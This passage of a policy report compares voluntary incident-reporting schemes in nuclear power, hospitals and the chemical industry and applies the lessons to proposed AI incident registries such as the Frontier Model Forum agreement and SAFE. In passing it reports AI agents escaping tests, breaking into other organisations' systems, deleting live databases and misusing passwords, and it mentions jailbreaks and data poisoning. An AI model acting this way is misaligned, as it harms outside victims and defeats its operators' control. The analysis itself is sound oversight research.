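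After an evaluation, INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the ratings with other members but does not publish them. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each of their companies had done. Executives with good ratings received praise in front of their peers, and those with poor ratings had their results compared in front of the same group.

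Peer pressure alone did not always make plant owners act. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, failed to correct the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's senior management in a damning report, and the president and chairman soon left. INPO's criticism helped bring about the change of leadership, but years of similar confidential criticism had achieved much less before the regulator closed the plant.

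No law requires a company to join INPO, but staying out would be very difficult. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, made membership a condition of its cover, and operators need insurance to run their plants. The NRC also came to rely on INPO for some work, such as accrediting training programmes. A company that quit would have to find another insurer, explain its decision to the NRC and face the other companies whose future it had put at risk. Rees argues that INPO's authority depended on the background threat of government action.

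Every American nuclear plant then joined INPO, which eliminated selection in who participated, because badly run plants could not stay out. Site visits also reduced selection in what plants reported, because evaluators could find problems that a plant had not reported. But universal membership left no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members.

The industry's performance improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Unexpected shutdowns stress a plant's equipment and safety systems, so their frequency is a useful indicator, but it doesn't directly measure the risk of a serious accident. The decline also has explanations other than INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners lost a great deal of money every day a plant was out of service.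 Rees makes a persuasive case that INPO changed how companies were managed, but he can't separate its effect from that of the NRC, which backed it.

INPO could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years when both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. Because INPO keeps its ratings confidential, outsiders can't easily test whether low-rated plants later have more trouble than high-rated ones.

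Of these four industries, nuclear power offers the closest parallel to a registry of AI developers, because an accident at one member company of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could ruin the others. INPO's history supports combining incident reports with visits, follow-up and comparison between chief executives, but it does not show that this combination would work among companies that could leave without losing their insurance.

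### Hospitals: most harm never becomes a report

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly in imitation of aviation, but their systems capture a small share of the harm to patients. The Inspector General of the US health department measured this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients to find events that had harmed them. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event.

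Staff had reported 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. The hospitals investigated 28 of the 40, and 5 led to changes in policy or practice. In most cases where staff did not report an event, the main reason was that they had not recognised it as reportable, often because they thought of it as an expected complication, rather than that they feared punishment. A promise of confidentiality would therefore do little to capture these missed events, but clearer definitions or a regular review of patient records might.

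More reporting would not automatically bring more improvement. Hospitals made changes after 5 of the events that staff reported, or one in eight. At that rate, they would have made about 37 changes if staff had reported all 293 events. But the rate might have fallen, because investigators have limited time and would have had seven times as many reports to handle.

The Inspector General studied the question again in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), using a sample of Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had captured about half of the events, compared with 14% in the earlier study. The two studies used different samples and may have counted captured events differently, so the rise may not be a real trend. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements.

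Both studies looked at reporting within hospitals. Congress created Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs) in 2005 to help hospitals learn from one another. A hospital can voluntarily send a PSO its incident reports and analyses, and the PSO looks for patterns across its members and advises them. Federal law makes this material privileged, so patients who sue generally can't obtain it or use it in court. This privilege is much closer to what a company would want than the protection ASRS gives pilots.

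*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), the Inspector General's study of the programme, found that 59% of general hospitals were working with a PSO. Nearly all of these hospitals found it valuable, and 80% thought that its feedback and analysis had helped to prevent future incidents. Hospitals that had joined and stayed are likely to view the programme more favourably than those that left or never joined. The study did not measure whether patients at member hospitals suffered less harm, so it is weak evidence that the programme made anyone safer.

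Many hospitals that did not work with a PSO considered it redundant because they already took part in other safety programmes. Uncertainty about the legal privilege was another obstacle. State laws also require hospitals to keep or submit some records of harm, and courts have disagreed about whether a hospital can protect such a record by sending it to a PSO. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Florida ruled that patients could obtain incident reports that state law required a hospital to create, even though the hospital had placed them in its PSO system. The economic models predict that legal protection will increase reporting, but hospital lawyers will discount a protection that may fail in court. PSOs also struggled to combine their records in a national database, partly because they did not all use the same format.

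*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in hospitals. It found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change particular procedures, but little evidence that the changes improved patients' outcomes or the hospitals' wider attitudes to safety. Few of the studies were designed to detect such effects, so the review does not prove that reporting is useless. A hospital that rewrites its instructions for a drug after an overdose still has to check whether overdoses became rarer.

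Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied the most visible part of aviation's approach, collecting reports, but neglected the investigation that makes them useful. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything, so they collected huge numbers of reports about familiar events, such as patients falling, and had little time to examine any of them. They also treated the totals as a measure of safety.

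Macrae recommended that hospitals collect fewer reports, concentrate on those that reveal new or poorly understood risks, and have people with the right expertise investigate them and help fix the problems. ASRS accepts far more reports than it can study closely, but its analysts screen every one and select a minority for full analysis. A hospital that copies only the reporting form will miss this screening. Even a good investigation can fail to bring about change if nobody has the time or authority to act on it. In the Inspector General's first study, 23 of the 28 investigations led to no change in policy or practice.

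## Studies of who joins voluntary programmes and what members leave out

To find out who joins a voluntary programme and what members leave out, researchers need data that the members do not control. They have found such data on power companies, chemical plants, health insurers and household energy use. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary safety code polluted more than similar companies outside it, and power companies reported cuts in greenhouse gases while their emissions were rising.

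### Reported cuts and actual emissions

Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy kept a registry in which companies could voluntarily report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas non-participants' emissions fell. About 60% of participating companies had rising emissions, according to *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, a University of Michigan press release on an early version of the study.

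A company could do this without lying, because the registry let it report individual projects and leave out the rest of its business. Suppose a utility saves 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by upgrading an old power station and adds 600,000 tonnes by opening a new one. It can report the 200,000 tonnes it saved, although its total emissions have risen by 400,000.

A utility's emissions also rise when it gains customers, even if it generates each unit of electricity more cleanly, so growth may explain some of the rise in participants' emissions. Kim and Lyon therefore looked at carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity, and found that taking part had no significant effect on it.

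Participants tended to be large companies under strong pressure from regulators. Companies facing more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join, possibly because those groups saw the registry as a way for companies to look greener than they were.

Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, cite recent evidence that poor performers don't always hide bad news. They argue that the decision to disclose depends on whether the information is financially material, meaning that it matters to investors. Members of a safety registry report failures instead of achievements, so they have more reason to omit things than to boast. But the registry's operator, like the Department of Energy, can't work out a member's total from items that the member has selected.

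### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In polls, only Americans who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

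Companies could avoid Responsible Care by staying out of the association, and those that joined reported on themselves, as in a voluntary incident registry. Each year they assessed their own progress, and the chief executive signed the assessment. The code required members to keep reducing their waste but let them choose their own targets, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

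King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked Responsible Care members against the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database that has recorded since 1987 how much of each listed chemical American factories release. Larger factories must report to it whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care. The data is not fully independent, because the factories measure their own releases.

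King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care. Members tended to be larger, to concentrate on chemicals and to have well-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join. King and Lenox had predicted this, reasoning that such firms could learn the most from other members and most needed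 protection from lawsuits and regulators.

Some members may have appeared to pollute more only because they measured their releases more carefully. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a voluntary programme attracts the best-run organisations. If members start with worse records, a simple comparison with non-members will make a useful programme look harmful.

### Whether members reduced pollution faster

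King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996, after allowing for differences in size, visibility and starting performance. When they compared each firm with its own record at other times, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this test relies on the few firms that joined or left during those years.

King and Lenox also found that after the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. That difference remained significant when they compared each firm with its own record. They suggest, as one explanation, that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a report on members alone could have presented the programme as a success.

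Two other economists, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, thought these results were hard to interpret. If companies join because they find pollution difficult to reduce, they will improve slowly whether or not membership helps them. They also doubted some of the data King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in a plant's size, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

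Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a company joins but has no other connection with pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to follow, so Dow is more likely to join. That pressure should not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to estimate how membership affects pollution there.

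Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset roughly four years of decline.

The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that it then uses in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in statistical tests, but the tests can't rule it out. The estimate also changed considerably between versions of the study. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version, covered 2,735 plants. In a regression that ignored why firms joined, membership was associated with about 20% more air pollution per employee. After correction for self-selection, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant. The main 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so it excludes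 the published estimate of a 15.1% increase in pollution intensity.

It is therefore uncertain whether membership made pollution worse. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that membership did not make members cut pollution faster, because neither pair of researchers found such a benefit. The earlier version also suggests that most of the gap between members and outsiders came from who joined.

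### Joining for appearance's sake

The economic models of withholding cover what a company reveals about itself. Membership is also a signal, and joining may be easier than the behaviour it is supposed to represent. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two resulting problems. Poor performers may join to disguise their records, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also stop trying after joining, which is a form of moral hazard.

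King and Lenox argue that a shared code can act as a smoke screen. Companies without one respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. When companies share a code, they can all point to the same commitments, and a careless member can use its membership after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders cannot easily check what members do.

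In 1992, activists from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

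Members faced little risk of punishment for such failures. By 2000 the association had never expelled a company for breaking the code. It offered help to members that made slow progress, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how severely competitors could punish one another.

This record is consistent with firms joining for appearance's sake, but pollution data don't show motives. A firm might join sincerely, hoping to learn from its peers, and then fail to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite more direct evidence from Michael Givel, who studied formerly confidential documents from the association and argued that the programme was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Even if the association wanted publicity, some members may have wanted to become safer.

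Companies can also get some of the publicity before they join, as the freight railroads did when they promised to enter the close-call reporting system. Researchers should therefore count a company as a participant from the day it starts to submit data.

### A better result for accidents

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) also used instrumental variables, examining 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%.

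Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a much smaller effect, 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. This is a reduction of about 15% if the same starting rate applies to both estimates. Matching can account only for differences that researchers have recorded, while instrumental variables can also deal with unrecorded ones if their assumptions hold. Both methods favour membership, but a company deciding whether to join would want to know which estimate is more accurate.

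Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can kill its workers and destroy its plant, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This might explain why the same members improved on accidents but not on pollution. Members of an AI registry could show a similar split. A developer whose agents keep deleting its own databases wants to learn how to stop them, even if nobody outside hears about it, but it has less to gain from fixing a weakness that lets customers harm strangers.

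### Sanctions and outside checks

Inspections that are likely to uncover broken promises give members a reason to keep their promises and make joining less attractive to companies that never intended to keep theirs. Both effects improve the members' average record, but only the first makes any company safer. A strict programme may therefore look more effective than a lax one simply because the worst companies stay away.

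King and Lenox proposed that industry programmes need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as regulators or independent certifiers. Their main example was INPO, which the nuclear regulator backed. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later described outside pressure and impartial checks as features of effective programmes. Rewards can also give companies a reason to submit to checks. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which companies certified as clean can delay inspections and possible fines.

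The chemical industry eventually added its own outside checks. It introduced voluntary peer reviews in 1996, but the reviewers did not examine a facility's emissions or look for breaches of regulations. In 2002, after King and Lenox published their criticism, the association announced that independent certification would become mandatory. That year, an industry representative responded to their findings by citing a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007.

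By the time the association made these changes, the code required little that the law didn't already require. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002.

In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. They compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and adjusting for which firms had chosen to join.

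Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and also found no significant change in how likely or severe accidents were.

One reason may be that the standard did not specify a level of emissions. To be certified, a company had to show auditors that it had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. The 2013 draft could also have missed some effect because it counted all members as certified from 2005. Some would not have completed their first audit until 2007, and members may have begun to prepare as soon as the association announced the change.

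Certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In the two studies that Vidovic and colleagues regard as the most systematic, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 certifies management systems rather than results, so the lack of an emissions limit can't fully explain why Responsible Care's certification had no visible effect. But facilities choose whether to seek ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care required certification of all its members at once. The larger reductions in the ISO studies may therefore reflect the commitment of companies that wanted certification, despite the researchers' attempts to correct for it.

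An AI registry could repeat Responsible Care's mistake if its auditors only confirmed that a developer had a procedure for reviewing incidents. To learn whether the developer was reporting incidents, the auditors would need to sample its agent sessions, look for incidents themselves and compare their findings with its submissions.

More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program*, which credits their participation with lower emissions and injury rates. As with NSQIP, only a comparison with non-members could show whether participation lowered those rates.

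### Health plans that stopped publishing

Poor performers may behave differently when a programme publishes their results. American health insurers could choose to send quality scores to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a private organisation, and let it publish them. The scores covered routine care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. In *Relationship Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMOs' Subsequent Public Disclosure of Quality-of-Care Scores* (2002), McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues followed roughly 300 health plans a year in the late 1990s to see which stopped disclosing.

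Plans with low scores were between three and six times as likely as those with high scores to stop publishing them the following year. This pattern was visible because each plan had published its scores before it withdrew. A registry that has always been confidential would give outsiders no such record.

Withdrawals of this kind raise the average of the plans that remain. If three plans vaccinate 60%, 75% and 90% of children, their average is 75%. If the plan at 60% stops reporting, the average rises to 82.5%, although no more children have been vaccinated.

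The obvious explanation is that weak plans left out of embarrassment, but some may have been short of money and cut an optional expense. Poor record-keeping could also have lowered a plan's scores, since an unrecorded vaccination may not count, and made the scores expensive to produce. Organisers who want to keep members need to know the reason, because a plan with bad records needs help with its data, while an embarrassed one may need confidentiality. The published average is misleading whatever the reason.

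Among chemical companies, by contrast, firms with high emissions were more likely to join Responsible Care, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with them. One plausible reason is that Responsible Care let poor performers benefit from the programme's reputation without publishing how they compared with other members, whereas the insurers' scheme exposed them. If so, a confidential AI registry could attract developers with bad records, and would lose some of them if it began to publish rankings. Two programmes in different industries are not enough to establish this as a rule.

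### Early adopters

Selection can also mislead researchers who have run a good randomised trial. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) examined a programme in which the company Opower sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Utilities decided whether to adopt the programme. Within each site, Opower randomly chose which households received the letters, so comparing them with the other households gave a reliable estimate of the effect at that site.

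Allcott had results from 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households. He used the first 10 sites to predict the savings at the next 101, and the predictions were too high by about half a percentage point of energy use. That is a large error for a programme that typically saved one or two per cent. Adjusting for detailed data on the households' characteristics did not remove it.

Utilities in areas with more environmentalists were quicker to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. The early utilities also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. When they later extended the programme to other customers, the average saving fell.

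The letters still worked at later sites, though less well, so Allcott's result is not an argument against peer comparison. Other things that affect energy use may also have changed by the time those sites adopted the programme. Even so, his findings make it risky to judge a registry by its first members. If three enthusiastic AI developers halve their incidents after receiving peer comparisons, a reluctant fourth may achieve much less. More trials among enthusiastic developers would make the estimate more precise for companies like them, but wouldn't make it more accurate for the fourth.

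### When both kinds of selection operate

Participation selection and reporting selection can together make a registry's figures almost uninformative, even if no member lies. Suppose there are ten AI developers, each running the same number of agent sessions. Five are careful and five are less careful:

| Developers | True incidents per million sessions | Share reported | Reported incidents per million sessions | Number that join |
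|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 80% | 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Less careful | 40 | 25% | 10 | 1 of 5 |

The less careful developers have four times as many incidents, but their reported rate is only a quarter higher because they miss or withhold most of them. The average that the registry calculates from its five members is

(4 × 8 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 8.4.

The true average for all ten developers is

(5 × 10 + 5 × 40) / 10 = 25,

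or about three times as high. The members' own true average is 16, because four of them have 10 incidents per million sessions and one has 40. Recruiting the other five developers would barely improve the registry's figure. With all ten as members and the same reporting habits, its average would be 9. If the existing five reported everything instead, it would be 16, which would at least be correct for them.

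Membership could also follow the pattern that King and Lenox found, with one careful developer and four less careful ones. The members' true average would then be 34, but the registry would calculate 9.6. Someone comparing 8.4 with 9.6 would think the two groups were about equally safe, although one has more than twice as many incidents as the other.

Before the registry has had any effect, its original five members have a true average of 16, compared with 34 for the developers outside it.

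Now suppose one of the careful members reduces its incidents from 10 to 9 per million sessions and starts to report all of them. Its reported rate rises by 12.5%, from 8 to 9, even though its actual rate fell by 10%. Meanwhile, if the less careful member cuts its incidents from 40 to 30 and still reports a quarter of them, its reported rate falls to 7.5, the lowest in the registry. Comparing members by reported rate would then make the most dangerous one look the safest.

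Auditors could correct much of this by checking a random sample of each member's sessions. If they found 40 incidents in the less careful member's original sample and only 10 of those appeared in its reports, they could estimate that it reports 25% of its incidents. Dividing its reported rate of 10 by 0.25 gives the true rate of 40. The correction depends on how well the auditors recognise incidents, and it doesn't cover developers that have not joined.

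## The sharing schemes AI developers have set up or proposed

Six large AI developers have agreed to share some safety information with one another, and they say this has already led to improvements. They have not published figures that would let outsiders check this claim. In the second half of 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, companies and governments proposed several broader schemes. None of these seems to have started collecting incident reports yet.

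### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its mandate has included setting up secure channels for safety information since July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It also practised sharing material that members had published anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, the Forum helped notify the relevant researchers at other firms.

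The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

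A language trick that gets past a filter is clearly a vulnerability, the first category. A coding agent that finds a stray password and deletes a live database is harder to classify. The incident reveals a flaw, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve an attacker, and here there was none. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does, yet its agreement doesn't list them as a category. A monthly rate of unauthorised actions has no obvious place in the agreement either.

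The Forum kept the agreement's scope narrow so that the information would reach the teams that work on these risks. Macrae similarly advised hospitals to collect fewer reports and give them to people who can act on them. The narrow scope also makes the agreement closer to an exchange of warnings about attacks than to a general incident registry.

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a developer that receives a jailbreak from a rival can test its own model against it, generate data to train the model to refuse, or adjust its monitoring to catch similar attempts. It can't use the information simply to build a better product.

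This restriction makes sharing less risky for a developer, because rivals may use its information only for defense. But it would be hard to enforce. A company that learns a competitor's model is alarmingly good at finding software flaws also learns how advanced the model is, and its staff can't forget this when they plan their own research.

The Forum also set up legal and technical measures to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But a contract between six companies can't bind anyone else, so a regulator or a court might still demand what they shared. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a legal duty to report. In May 2026, it told a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

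### Evidence for the Forum's claims

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this information had supported their efforts to improve safety. By May the Forum was making a stronger claim, that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

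Neither document gives an example of such an improvement or reports how many items members shared, how many members contributed, or how often a recipient changed anything. The Forum named one product of the exchange, a set of practice documents and test data for handling questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In February it promised to share more about these later in the year.

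The claim may well be true. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so even a few shared examples could be useful. But the Forum is reporting on its own success, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. It has also given outsiders less to check than NASA, which publishes counts of ASRS reports and alerts.

The Forum could produce better evidence without naming anyone by publishing the average fall in jailbreak success rates across its members. For example, a member might receive 40 jailbreaks, try them on its own model the same day, and find that 24 work. If only 3 of the 40 work a month later, the success rate has fallen from 60% to 7.5%.

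That fall might have happened without the warning, because developers constantly look for jailbreaks themselves. To find out, the Forum could run the same 40 prompts on models from companies outside the agreement. If those companies had fixed a similar share of the vulnerabilities in the same month, sharing probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies outside the Forum may have smaller safety teams, but it would be easy to make because anyone can buy access to their models.

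Membership has grown more slowly than the Forum hoped. In February it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working towards this. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not among the six participating companies.

### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be much closer to an event-reporting system. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced in July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) put the draft out for comment on 4 August. Hugging Face helped write it, along with Nvidia, Red Hat and the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike.

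Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what members would have to report, including any case in which an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if their agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule addresses a problem that has already occurred, when a configuration error left some of Anthropic's tests connected to the internet and its models attacked real targets.

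Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 2 November that one of its agents has entered a supplier's server and copied customer records. If SAFE's deadlines run from the discovery, the developer would have to:

- tell the supplier as soon as possible, and its own customers by Thursday 5 November if their data may have leaked;
- send SAFE a confidential report by Friday 6 November;
- publish a preliminary account by 2 December, when appropriate;
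- provide an update on its repairs by 31 January.

SAFE's staged deadlines are sensible because only an initial report is due in the first week. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports are unreliable when a deadline leaves no time to find the cause. SAFE members would also have to preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions so that investigators could reconstruct the event.

The public report makes SAFE very different from ASRS, the system its designers say they modelled it on. A pilot who reports to NASA doesn't have to publish an account a month later, but a developer that files a confidential report under SAFE does. This could make developers reluctant to report at all, especially if the victim has not noticed the intrusion. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the requirement is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. SAFE will remain mostly confidential if members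 often rely on this exception. If they rarely use it, outsiders will learn more from each report, but SAFE may receive fewer reports.

SAFE would have no legal safe harbour to protect companies whose reports contain damaging admissions. In the example, the supplier could sue and might try to use the developer's own report as evidence. SAFE therefore can't guarantee that a report won't be used against its author, a guarantee Reynard considered essential. Its organisers expect members to take part anyway because security professionals are used to sharing information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but the companies most worried about lawsuits may not have joined the discussion.

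Only a government can provide the kind of protection that hospitals get when they report to a Patient Safety Organization. In November 2026, an Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for people who report AI incidents and near misses. But the plan for new AI rules that the government announced the same day did not mention limits on how it could use reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

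### What SAFE could learn

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and it can record each action the agent takes. These records can be more informative than a flight recorder's because they may include the agent's instructions and the reasons it gave for its actions, though those may not be the real reasons. They can also contain passwords and customers' data, so companies have good reason not to share them in full.

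SAFE may have an advantage over ASRS in getting lessons into use, because it plans to publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other organisations can install. A pilot has to read an alert and remember it, whereas a company can add a rule to its software and check that the rule stops the agent. A general weakness in how models behave would be harder to fix this way.

Another strength is that SAFE invites reports from organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. A bank could report that an agent built on OpenAI's model had misused a password, even though OpenAI does not belong to the alliance. Victims could report too. But a developer may be the only one who knows about a near miss in its own tests.

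The companies that had run the most of these tests were largely absent from the alliance. It grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Microsoft was a member and Amazon contributed software, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, and its organisers were still vetting hundreds of applicants, so the four companies' absence doesn't show that they have worse records or want to hide them.

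Besides sharing incidents, the alliance promotes open-source AI, and Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that Nvidia wanted to "get in front of" the debate about regulation. The chemical industry had a similar motive when it created Responsible Care. This doesn't make SAFE a publicity exercise, but it is a reason to judge it by how many incidents members submit rather than how many companies have joined.

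The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 September that the alliance had joined the foundation, which should be a more neutral host for SAFE than Nvidia. As of December 2026, SAFE still appears to be a proposal.

### MITRE and databases of news reports

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a smaller AI incident-sharing initiative in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the account with a trusted group of organisations. It considers submitters for membership of that group, which is a weaker form of limiting access to contributors.

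The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that searches the news automatically. A developer can't keep an incident out of either one by declining to join, and nobody has to trust the operators with confidential information.

News databases only include incidents that become news. Journalists are likely to hear about a chatbot that gives a celebrity dangerous advice, but not about an agent that a human approver stopped just before it deleted a database. The databases therefore contain few near misses, and a rise in their totals may reflect growing public interest in AI. They are still useful for checking a confidential registry. If a well-documented public incident is missing from the registry, its operator can ask the developer why.

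### Singapore's proposal

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which interested countries and organisations would share information about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he suggested that participants first agree on common categories and what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

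Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail. He wanted the pilot to include serious near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

A second source of reports would be valuable even if it were incomplete, because it could show how much the first source misses. Suppose a developer records 60 serious failures of a product in a year. Its customers separately report 40, of which 24 are also on the developer's list. The developer therefore caught 24 of the customers' 40, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all failures, the total was about

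60 / 0.6 = 100.

The estimated total is therefore about 100 failures, although the two lists together contain only 76. This estimate assumes that customers and the developer notice failures independently. But both are likely to notice spectacular failures and miss subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher. The method also requires matching reports across the two lists, which is difficult if each source removes identifying details before sharing them.

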